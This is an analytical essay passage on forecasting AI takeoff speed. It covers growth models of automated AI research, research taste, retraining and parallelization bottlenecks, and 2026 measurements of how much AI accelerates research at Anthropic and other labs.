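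Jones's law can't produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, because it raises A to a fixed power. If that power is above 1, growth becomes infinite in finite time. The A log A law does allow such growth, and it could hold if researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number. Ord admits that this is a narrow possibility and that duplicated work could easily rule it out. But once he includes a generation time that can't fall to zero, growth of this kind becomes the normal outcome.

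This has a limited effect on forecasts, since hardly anyone expects software to become infinitely good. In practice, it matters in the late stages, when rounds can't get any shorter. If each round then improves software by the same percentage, growth stops accelerating and settles into a fast exponential.

Such a floor slows progress in calendar time but doesn't cap the multiplier, which is the ratio between AI and human progress. Human researchers working alone would keep slowing down as improvements got harder to find, so the multiplier could keep rising even if AI progress continued at a constant pace. That pace could still be dangerous. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-only progress every year.

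### Work that has to be done in order

The research itself also limits how fast progress can be. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds. The usual growth law has no such limit, even when λ is well below 1.

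AI research has the same problem. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side but don't shorten each run. Researchers also have to coordinate, which limits how many can usefully work together. Trammell expects that AIs' advantage over humans in coordination could bring a large one-time jump in that number, followed by a new limit.

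The limit can rise as tools for coordination and simulation improve, and the outcome depends on how fast it rises. Jones's law gives a simple version. Take λ = 1 and β = 0.72, so r is 1.39, and suppose the largest research effort that a company can use grows as A^p:

- **p of 1 or more:** the limit keeps up with the number of AI researchers. Each doubling of software takes 82% as long as the last, as before.
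- **p = 0.8:** progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes 95% as long as the last.
- **p = 0.72:** every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.

These correspond to Trammell's three cases. If p were lower still, progress would slow. An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs but no longer sufficient. Estimates of r from a past in which labour was usually the scarcer input don't measure p.

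A bottleneck in experiment compute or waiting time caps the multiplier used to convert from human-only years, but the cap rises as tools improve. At any given moment, it limits the gain from adding more AI researchers. It limits the gain from smarter researchers less, so it is a stronger objection to models that count copies than to models that rely on better research taste.

Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which adding agents stops helping. This experiment would cost less than most in the field.

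### Retraining from scratch

The most obvious delay is the time it takes to train a new model. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such processes would slow progress.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay from retraining in two ways. The first starts with a guess that software must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company can halve training time by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model on half the compute. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

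The penalty is proportionally larger when acceleration is faster. If one doubling of software would have doubled the pace, the company now needs two. In Chan and colleagues' example, where progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software. If it takes one more doubling, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months.

This calculation assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter. Forethought notes that the delay could be much larger if developers can't spread the training over enough chips at once. The need to do computations in order matters most here. Ord expects training time to stop falling at some point, which would end this kind of acceleration.

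Forethought's other estimate comes from a simulation in which full automation arrives suddenly, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025 and training still takes 100 days. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity in the equations.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
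|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In this calculation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the first. Most of the difference comes from whether companies have shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over the research. A gradual transition would give them time to do so.

The simulation also favors fast takeoff more than its title suggests, because the simulated company can add new training to what its model has already learned. Training each model from scratch would take longer. On the other hand, a company can speed up progress by improving a finished model with better tools or further training, and by continuing its research while the next model trains.

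Training time adds directly to the length of takeoff. The human-only years include training runs, so dividing them by a multiplier of 2,000 treats a 100-day run as if it took a little over an hour. Kokotajlo and Lifland's last step, from SIAR to ASI, takes 0.16 years, or about two months, which is shorter than a current training run. If each of their three steps needed one 100-day run that couldn't overlap with the research, takeoff would lengthen from about 0.9 years to 1.7. With 30-day runs it would take 1.1 years, and each extra generation of models a step required would add another month.

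## What changes when research taste is modelled separately?

For each step, the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 takeoff forecast relied on guesses about how long people would take on their own and how much AI would speed them up. In December 2025 the group replaced it with the *AI Futures Model*, which calculates both from how quickly AI gets better at research. The new model treats coding and research taste as separate skills because they run into different limits. Faster coding lets a company set up more experiments until it has no chips left to run them on. Better taste improves the experiments themselves, so it helps even when the supply of chips is fixed.

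The new model gives a slower takeoff. At Lifland's median values, progress on a fixed supply of chips no longer accelerates by itself, though it does in 38% of his simulations.

### How the model works

People and AI systems together supply coding labour, L. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as AI improves. Extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another (σ is about 1/3), so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit total coding labour.

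Coding labour and experiment compute, K, determine experiment throughput, X:

X = (α × K^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

This is the constant-σ formula from the debate about compute bottlenecks, with σ at 0.87 and two extra exponents for diminishing returns. The exponent of 0.5 means that a hundred times as many coders working in parallel count as only ten times as much labour. If both inputs have equal weight and throughput starts at 1, a hundredfold increase in coding labour raises throughput to 2.9, a tenfold increase in chips raises it to 2.0, and unlimited coding labour raises it to 87. The modellers are very unsure about the gain from unlimited coding labour, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200.

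Research effort is throughput multiplied by taste, T, so a company whose taste doubles learns twice as much from the same experiments:

E = T × X

Jones's law then turns effort into software efficiency. The exponent on E is 1, because the formula for throughput already allows for duplicated work:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E

Multiplying A by training compute, C, gives effective compute. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and improves its research taste, which completes the feedback loop.

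The scale for taste comes from people. The modellers assume that taste among researchers is lognormal and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median one. AI moves up this scale by the same number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold, which makes its taste a power of effective compute:

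AI's taste = constant × (C × A)^m

AI systems replace every researcher whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's taste is the average across everyone who is left, AI included. The average therefore rises slowly at first. An AI with median taste would replace the bottom half of the staff and raise the average by about 12%, while an AI as good as the best researcher would more than triple it.

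### What the modellers judge instead of human-only years

Takeoff in this model starts with the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff. This is an easier milestone than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to be very fast and numerous. To estimate how much effective compute an AC would need, the modellers used time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. The modellers extrapolated the trend to the time horizon they thought an AC would need, then converted the result into effective compute.

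From there on, two equations replace guesses about how many years people would need to close each gap. The taste equation gives the effective compute at which AI matches the top human researcher and becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Jones's law gives the amount of research needed to reach that level of compute.

The median values in the published calculation are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. At these values, AI needs about 200 times as much effective compute to go from median taste to the best, an improvement of about 3.7 times (200^0.248). If all of that has to come from software, the research stock must grow by a factor of about 5.3 (200^0.315), compared with only 1.5 in AI 2027's central case. Starting from AI 2027's stock of ten years, people would need 43 years to close this gap instead of five. They would need about 1,400 years instead of 19 to close the next gap, from SAR to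 a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR).

These waiting times depend mainly on m, which combines two estimates. One is the 3.7-fold difference between the best and the median researcher, close to the 3.25 in the AI 2027 survey. The other is how many standard deviations of taste AI gains as effective compute grows, which the modellers call the taste slope. They estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. The slope affects takeoff speed more than any other parameter, yet Lifland said on AXRP that nobody had publicly studied how fast AI's taste improves.

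The throughput formula depends on guesses about what human teams would achieve with ten times the computing power or with unlimited coding labour. Modellers also have to judge how good an AC's taste is when it arrives. They still have to make the hardest judgement in AI 2027, which is how far beyond an SAR an AI must be to match top experts in every other field. The modellers call their translation from research skill to general ability "very rough".

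A survey of 12 people gives some support for the lognormal scale. The modellers compared the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top researchers with the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top. On a lognormal scale the two should be equal, and the median ratio was 1.01 for a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for 100. The modellers warned against relying on such a small survey.

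### The taste-only singularity

The modellers use the term "taste-only singularity" for a case in which improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of the progress multiplier, which they now call uplift, take less time than the last. In this case, AI has fully automated research, the supply of chips is fixed and coding no longer improves.

The condition follows from the equations. With C, K and L fixed, effort rises as A^m, so

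growth rate of A = constant × A^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is above β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This is the usual threshold of r = 1, with r = m/β. Each doubling of uplift takes b = 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

At the median values, r is 0.79 and b is 1.21, so each doubling of uplift takes about 20% longer than the last. For AI 2027, the modellers estimated that each doubling would take about two thirds as long as the last. They took AI 2027's r to be 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which gives ratios of 64% and 78%. The original forecast's central case implied an r of about 4, which would give 59%. The modellers attribute most of the change to their new estimate of how quickly taste improves, since they had already estimated the gap between the best and median researchers and their β is fairly favourable to fast progress.

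Results vary widely around the median. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in AI 2027, with b below 0.7. This share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Doublings tend to shrink faster when AI automates coding early because some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after that milestone, and because the modellers assumed that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at taste.

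An r of 0.79 is well inside Forethought's range for fixed hardware, but it comes from different evidence. The AI Futures Project estimates how much each researcher's choices improve, rather than how many extra researchers an improvement is worth. Neither group has direct measurements of the quantity that matters most in its own approach.

### Why takeoff can be fast without it

In the new model, unlike in AI 2027, a company's supply of chips keeps growing during takeoff, and near the threshold this makes a great difference. More training compute improves AI's taste directly, and more experiment compute raises throughput. If coding labour is already abundant, the growth rate of software is proportional to

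A^(m−β) × C^m × K^0.65

At the median values, a doubling of software lowers the growth rate by only about 5%. A doubling of chips for both training and experiments raises it by 86%, enough to offset the slowdown from about 13 doublings of software. A company that keeps buying chips can therefore speed up for years even though its taste-only r is below 1.

For the same reason, takeoff is slower if it begins later, because the modellers expect the supply of chips to grow more slowly in the 2030s. A commenter noticed that making each doubling of the coding time horizon slightly harder lengthened the time from AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) from 2.7 years to more than four, although that parameter should affect only when the AC arrives. One of the modellers tested the chip-supply explanation by changing other parameters to delay the AC. Whichever one he changed, an AC that arrived around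 the start of 2040 led to ASI about four years and two months later.

Kokotajlo isn't sure that late takeoffs would be slower. Companies will have accumulated huge numbers of chips by the 2030s, and he thinks the first methods to reach the milestones may use those chips inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for rapid improvement.

Lifland adjusted the output of his simulations before giving his own forecast:

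| Time from AC to ASI | Simulations | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | About 5 years | 2 years |

Lifland shortened his takeoff estimate mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Companies with abundant AI labour could also move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment and arrived at a median of 1.5 years. He considers the model the best available on the subject, but trusts it less for the speed of takeoff than for the date of the AC. Considerations outside the model cut Lifland's median by more than half, so his two-year estimate is better read as a judgement informed by the model than as the model's result.

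Takeoff also starts later. At median parameters, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, almost five years later than in the old model. About two of those years come from a smaller boost from early AI systems, partly because the modellers corrected their mistake about lasting uplift. New parameter values, slower growth of chips and staff, and the need for experiment compute each account for about a year.

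### Objections to the treatment of taste

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, went through the model with its builders and doubted its assumption that a company's research taste is the average of its researchers' taste. The best researchers set the direction for everyone else, so they should count for more than their numbers suggest. The modellers agreed, and had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. An accurate version would have to track how much computing power each person and each AI gets for experiments. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI make better choices together than either would alone. If top researchers already guide most of a company's work, its taste today is better than the average implies, and an AI that only matches them adds less than it does in the model.

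Kwa also questioned whether the scale continues above the human range. It implies that an SIAR's ideas would be about 50 times as good as the median researcher's (3.7 cubed, for three median-to-best gaps), and he had no idea whether that was realistic. The modellers answered that the full model includes an upper limit on taste, so the gains shrink as AI approaches it. They defended the exponential scale only as a good approximation around the human range. The step from SAR to SIAR therefore still depends on extrapolation as much as it did in AI 2027.

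Another commenter objected to treating taste as a general ability. He argued that researchers acquire taste by running experiments, and that it becomes outdated as their field moves into unfamiliar areas. An AI could get a one-time head start by reading every textbook and interviewing every expert. In the model, AI's taste depends on effective compute, not on how many experiments the company has run. If the commenter is right, a shortage of experiments would limit taste as well as throughput, and the main reason to expect taste to escape the compute bottleneck would be much weaker.

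The model also divides a company's computing power between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions. A commenter asked why it doesn't assume that companies choose the best division. The modellers hadn't made this a priority because they expected it to matter less than other things, and the best division turned out to be hard to define. For example, a company that wanted the most effective compute by the end of the year would use all its computing power for experiments first and then switch entirely to training, which no real company does. Fixed proportions probably understate how well a company could respond to a bottleneck, but nobody has calculated by how much.

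### A version without taste

Kwa's broader complaint was that the model has 33 parameters and that its dates depend too heavily on time horizons. Changing the single parameter for how much harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. He built an alternative with eight parameters, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has no separate research taste and no time horizons:

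dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^a × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

Here L is human labour, C is computing power, and a and ζ set the returns to each. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve with effective compute but never reaches 100%. People do only the remaining tasks, so automating 99% of the work makes them 100 times as productive. Research speeds up much less because a is small. When a is 0.21, roughly the middle of Kwa's range, this hundredfold gain makes research only 2.6 times faster.

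Even so, the median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032, and in most simulations software efficiency rises between a thousandfold and ten-million-fold by 2035. Much of this progress comes from growth in computing power. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls its inputs educated guesses, so the exact dates deserve little weight. The model does show that very powerful AI in the 2030s doesn't depend on the disputed parameters for taste, as long as computing power keeps growing and progress doesn't stall.

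METR presents its simpler model, which leaves out research taste, as a model of when automation arrives and not of what follows. Without taste, software progress can become faster than exponential only if growth in labour or computing power does. The model leaves out the speed of takeoff after a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so it can't be used to check the AI Futures Project's two-year estimate.

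### The updates of 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long a time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he required of an AC from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. He also adjusted his takeoff parameters to make takeoff slightly faster.

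Lifland still required a time horizon of 125 years. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, he calculated that this one difference moved the AC's arrival by 14 months. Their largest disagreement about takeoff was over the taste slope, which Lifland put at 2.1 and Kokotajlo at 3.0. Replacing Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's lengthened the time from AC to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

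A second update followed in the summer. The AI Futures Project now estimates the date of the AC in three ways: from time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers). It gives coding uplift the most weight. For a simple version of that method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up factor minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the AC in the spring of 2028.

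All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had made the estimates, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Overall, their dates have moved slightly earlier since April. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, gives the AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

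The summer update also changed the takeoff forecast in two opposite ways. The model now simulates the training run needed to use software improvements, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But early results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests research taste, suggested that taste was improving faster than Lifland had thought. On tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts. The results were unpublished when the forecasters used them.

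The table shows the new estimates and what they imply for the taste-only singularity. The last column scales December's m in proportion to the taste slope and to the logarithm of the ratio between the best and median researchers, and keeps β at 0.315. It assumes that Lifland's slope was already 2.1 in December.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Best researcher relative to median | Each uplift doubling relative to the last |
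|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 121% |
| Lifland, after the update | 2.3 | 4 | 107% |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 92% |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 89% |

The three forecasters' medians fall on both sides of the threshold, all fairly close to it, and none is near AI 2027's ratio of two thirds. The difference between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians determines whether taste alone would sustain an explosion, but it is smaller than the uncertainty each acknowledges.

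Lifland and Halstead also still adjust the model's output by hand. Both speed up takeoff to account for the automation of hardware research and production. Halstead does this by capping the time from AC to an AI that matches top experts in virtually every field, giving equal probability to a cap of two years, five years, ten years and no cap. He also gives a 25% chance to a six-month minimum for this period, to allow for delays the model may have missed. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

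## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Takeoff forecasts need the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with AI help than without it. AI companies mostly publish other numbers, such as the share of their code that AI writes, and these can be far higher than the multiplier.

Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time coding and the rest choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Now suppose AI starts writing 90% of the code, and the researchers, who direct the AI and check its work, finish their coding five times faster. The supply of chips stays the same.

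| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Given | 90% |
| Time saved on tasks | A 100-hour project takes 60 + 40/5 = 68 hours | 32%, so people are 1.47 times as productive |
| Rise in total research effort | 1.47^(1/3), if labour is a third of research spending and computing power is the rest | 14% |
| Progress multiplier | 1.14^0.6, if λ is 0.6 | 1.08 |

AI can therefore write 90% of the code while software progress speeds up by only 8%. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress is 4% faster. The speedup would be larger if AI also helped people choose better experiments.

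### What AI companies have reported

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives some of the most detailed figures. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

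Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate from the eightfold figure how much more research people were doing, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A reader replied to Kwa that the share of time people used to spend coding limits how many more projects they can finish. If each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and coding used to take half of people's time, then even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is possible only if coding used to take at least seven eighths of their time, or if they now write more code per project. The second explanation is more plausible, and the extra code is probably worth less.

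In one example of such additional work from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done the work, so Claude didn't save the company four years of labor.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

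Both surveys rely on people's guesses about work they didn't do. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR's research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by asking various Claude models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not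 that it is better than the researchers'.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a six-level scale.

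This index measures the share of work done by AI, and a company can hand a quarter of its work to AI without getting much faster. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this share a relatively useless measure because AI also changes which work a company does.

OpenAI published two reports called *Research acceleration* in 2026, one in September and one in November. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday. This measures use, and an agent's workday may not be worth as much as a person's. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than usage because research has many possible bottlenecks.

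The November report estimates how often agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A 46% success rate doesn't mean people save 46% of their time, since someone still has to find and redo the failures.

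Google also uses AI for almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, according to a company statement quoted in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Yet Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, but they show that a company can use AI almost everywhere without an obvious change in its pace of progress.

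### How much faster must people work to double AI progress?

Even an accurate survey of productivity would leave the multiplier uncertain, because forecasters disagree about how much progress speeds up when people work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if everyone worked about five times faster. It estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies they would need to work about eight times faster.

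The example at the start of this section uses assumptions closer to Anthropic's view. If only software speeds up, it has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. With labour at a third of research spending, people would have to work 27 times faster to achieve that, even if λ were 1.

If AI progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, the fourfold gain reported in the survey would make progress about 1.8 times as fast under Redwood's guess, but only 1.3 times as fast under Anthropic's.

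### Measuring the pace of progress itself

An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring how fast the models improve. METR did so in the autumn, when its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

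According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

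This compares Anthropic with its own past, not with a company that has no AI help. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which allows a rough conversion to a progress multiplier:

- Let the old pace be 1, half of it from software and half from computing power.
- The pace is now 2, and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, of which software would contribute 0.6.
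- If AI speeds up only software, software's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1.4, so the multiplier is about 2.3.

The same calculation gives 1.5 if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 3.3 if it is three times as fast. These numbers are slightly too low because AI was already helping in the earlier period. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder, so a multiplier of 2 or 3 today would already be a substantial fraction of that.

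The measured acceleration also depends on the assumed start date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates from Anthropic. If the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, the index's growth rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate relies heavily on the jump to Mythos Preview two months later.

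Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, an acceleration almost as large as the one METR measured at Anthropic. This roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason step by step. METR thinks non-AI factors probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025 too, so its guess of 80% is important, but outsiders can't easily check it.

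Anthropic's own estimate was similar but less certain than its public statement suggested. In August, it said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

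### Could takeoff already have begun?

A speed-up of about 2 wouldn't by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. In early 2026, however, Kwa argued that takeoff might already have started. He assumed that AI was already doubling the pace of research at the leading company and that r, the returns to research effort, was 1.6. He thought both values were high but possible. With these values, Forethought's online takeoff model showed the company's effective engineering labour growing almost 1,000-fold in 12 months and a million-fold in 19. He equated the million-fold increase with about six years of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024.

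Kwa described an r of 1.6 as making each doubling 1.6 times faster than the last. Under the growth law, each doubling would be only 1.3 times faster, even if λ were 1.

Part of his evidence for the doubled pace was a colleague who seemed to work 30 times faster on some days. That estimate came from asking an AI model how long the colleague's finished tasks would have taken without help. One reader objected with an example from his own work. He used to spend about 2% of his time writing a certain kind of software test, and a new tool could now write a million of them a month. Writing that many by hand would have taken him 400 months, but he had never needed a million tests, so the tool made him about 2% more productive, not 400 times more productive.

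Kwa agreed that the two measures differ. He later reduced the estimate for his colleague's best days to about 10 times, and pointed out that Anthropic staff had reported a median twofold gain from Claude Opus 4.6. His own median guess for the speed-up in research was below 2, but he argued that nobody could rule out 2.

Another reader asked why AI's time horizons weren't already growing faster. Kwa suggested that the benchmark might be too imprecise to show a speedup, or that AI's help had replaced one-time gains from reinforcement learning. New research methods also take months to show up in finished models.

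The critic also objected that the online model starts from full automation, so its results don't apply to a company where people still do much of the research. Kwa replied that the equations were general enough to cover both cases. The critic agreed that they might be, but didn't accept that r is 1.6 today.

The critic has the better argument. When AI does a share f of the tasks, acceleration requires f × r above 1, even if AI can replace people fairly easily. With an r of 1.6, AI would have to do more than 62.5% of the work. If f were 26%, the share Claude led at Anthropic in August, f × r would be only 0.42. A doubled pace could then be a one-time gain that fades as improvements get harder to find.

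This doesn't fully refute Kwa, because f isn't fixed. Better AI can do its present tasks faster and also take over more tasks, and the formula leaves out the feedback from taking over more tasks.

### A threshold that doesn't assume full automation

Cunningham and colleagues include both effects by considering how much total research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

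(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, based on recent growth in efficiency and research inputs. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and use 6.5 for its response to software efficiency, meaning that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point has to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

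Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and it takes 4.5 gains of this size to double research effort. With a return of 1, meeting the threshold requires each doubling of software efficiency to double research effort. Full automation would achieve this in the simplest growth model, but partial automation could too if AI were taking over tasks quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the present value by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave engineers no clear benefit and that the later one made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product of the three terms is then 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

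Both the 9% and the 15% change a great deal under other plausible assumptions:

| Assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% |
| Staff are four times as productive, but labour is only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% |
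| Software efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 9% | 42% |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they note that labour is only part of research, so the present gain is smaller. But they also cite a tenfold estimate of software progress, which would already put AI research above the threshold. The 6.5 is also uncertain because it comes from the effect of additional training compute. Better algorithms may have a different effect, especially if they work best in large training runs.

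The survey also asked about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points belong to different models.

The 9% is also an average since February 2025, and the current gain per point may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's surveys don't clearly show a recent rise. The median self-reported gain went from 2 times with Opus 4.6 to 4 times with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the difference between these models at about 8 points, based on a graph of Anthropic's index, so this doubling is again about 9% per point.

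Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term without surveys. They multiply the value of one point, which is equivalent to 16% to 35% more copies of the AI, by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. That share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold, and if a point is worth only 16% more copies, even the whole budget would barely be enough. The share is unknown, but if it were 10%, each point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%.

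*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also concludes that the gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. It cites Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't a separate estimate.

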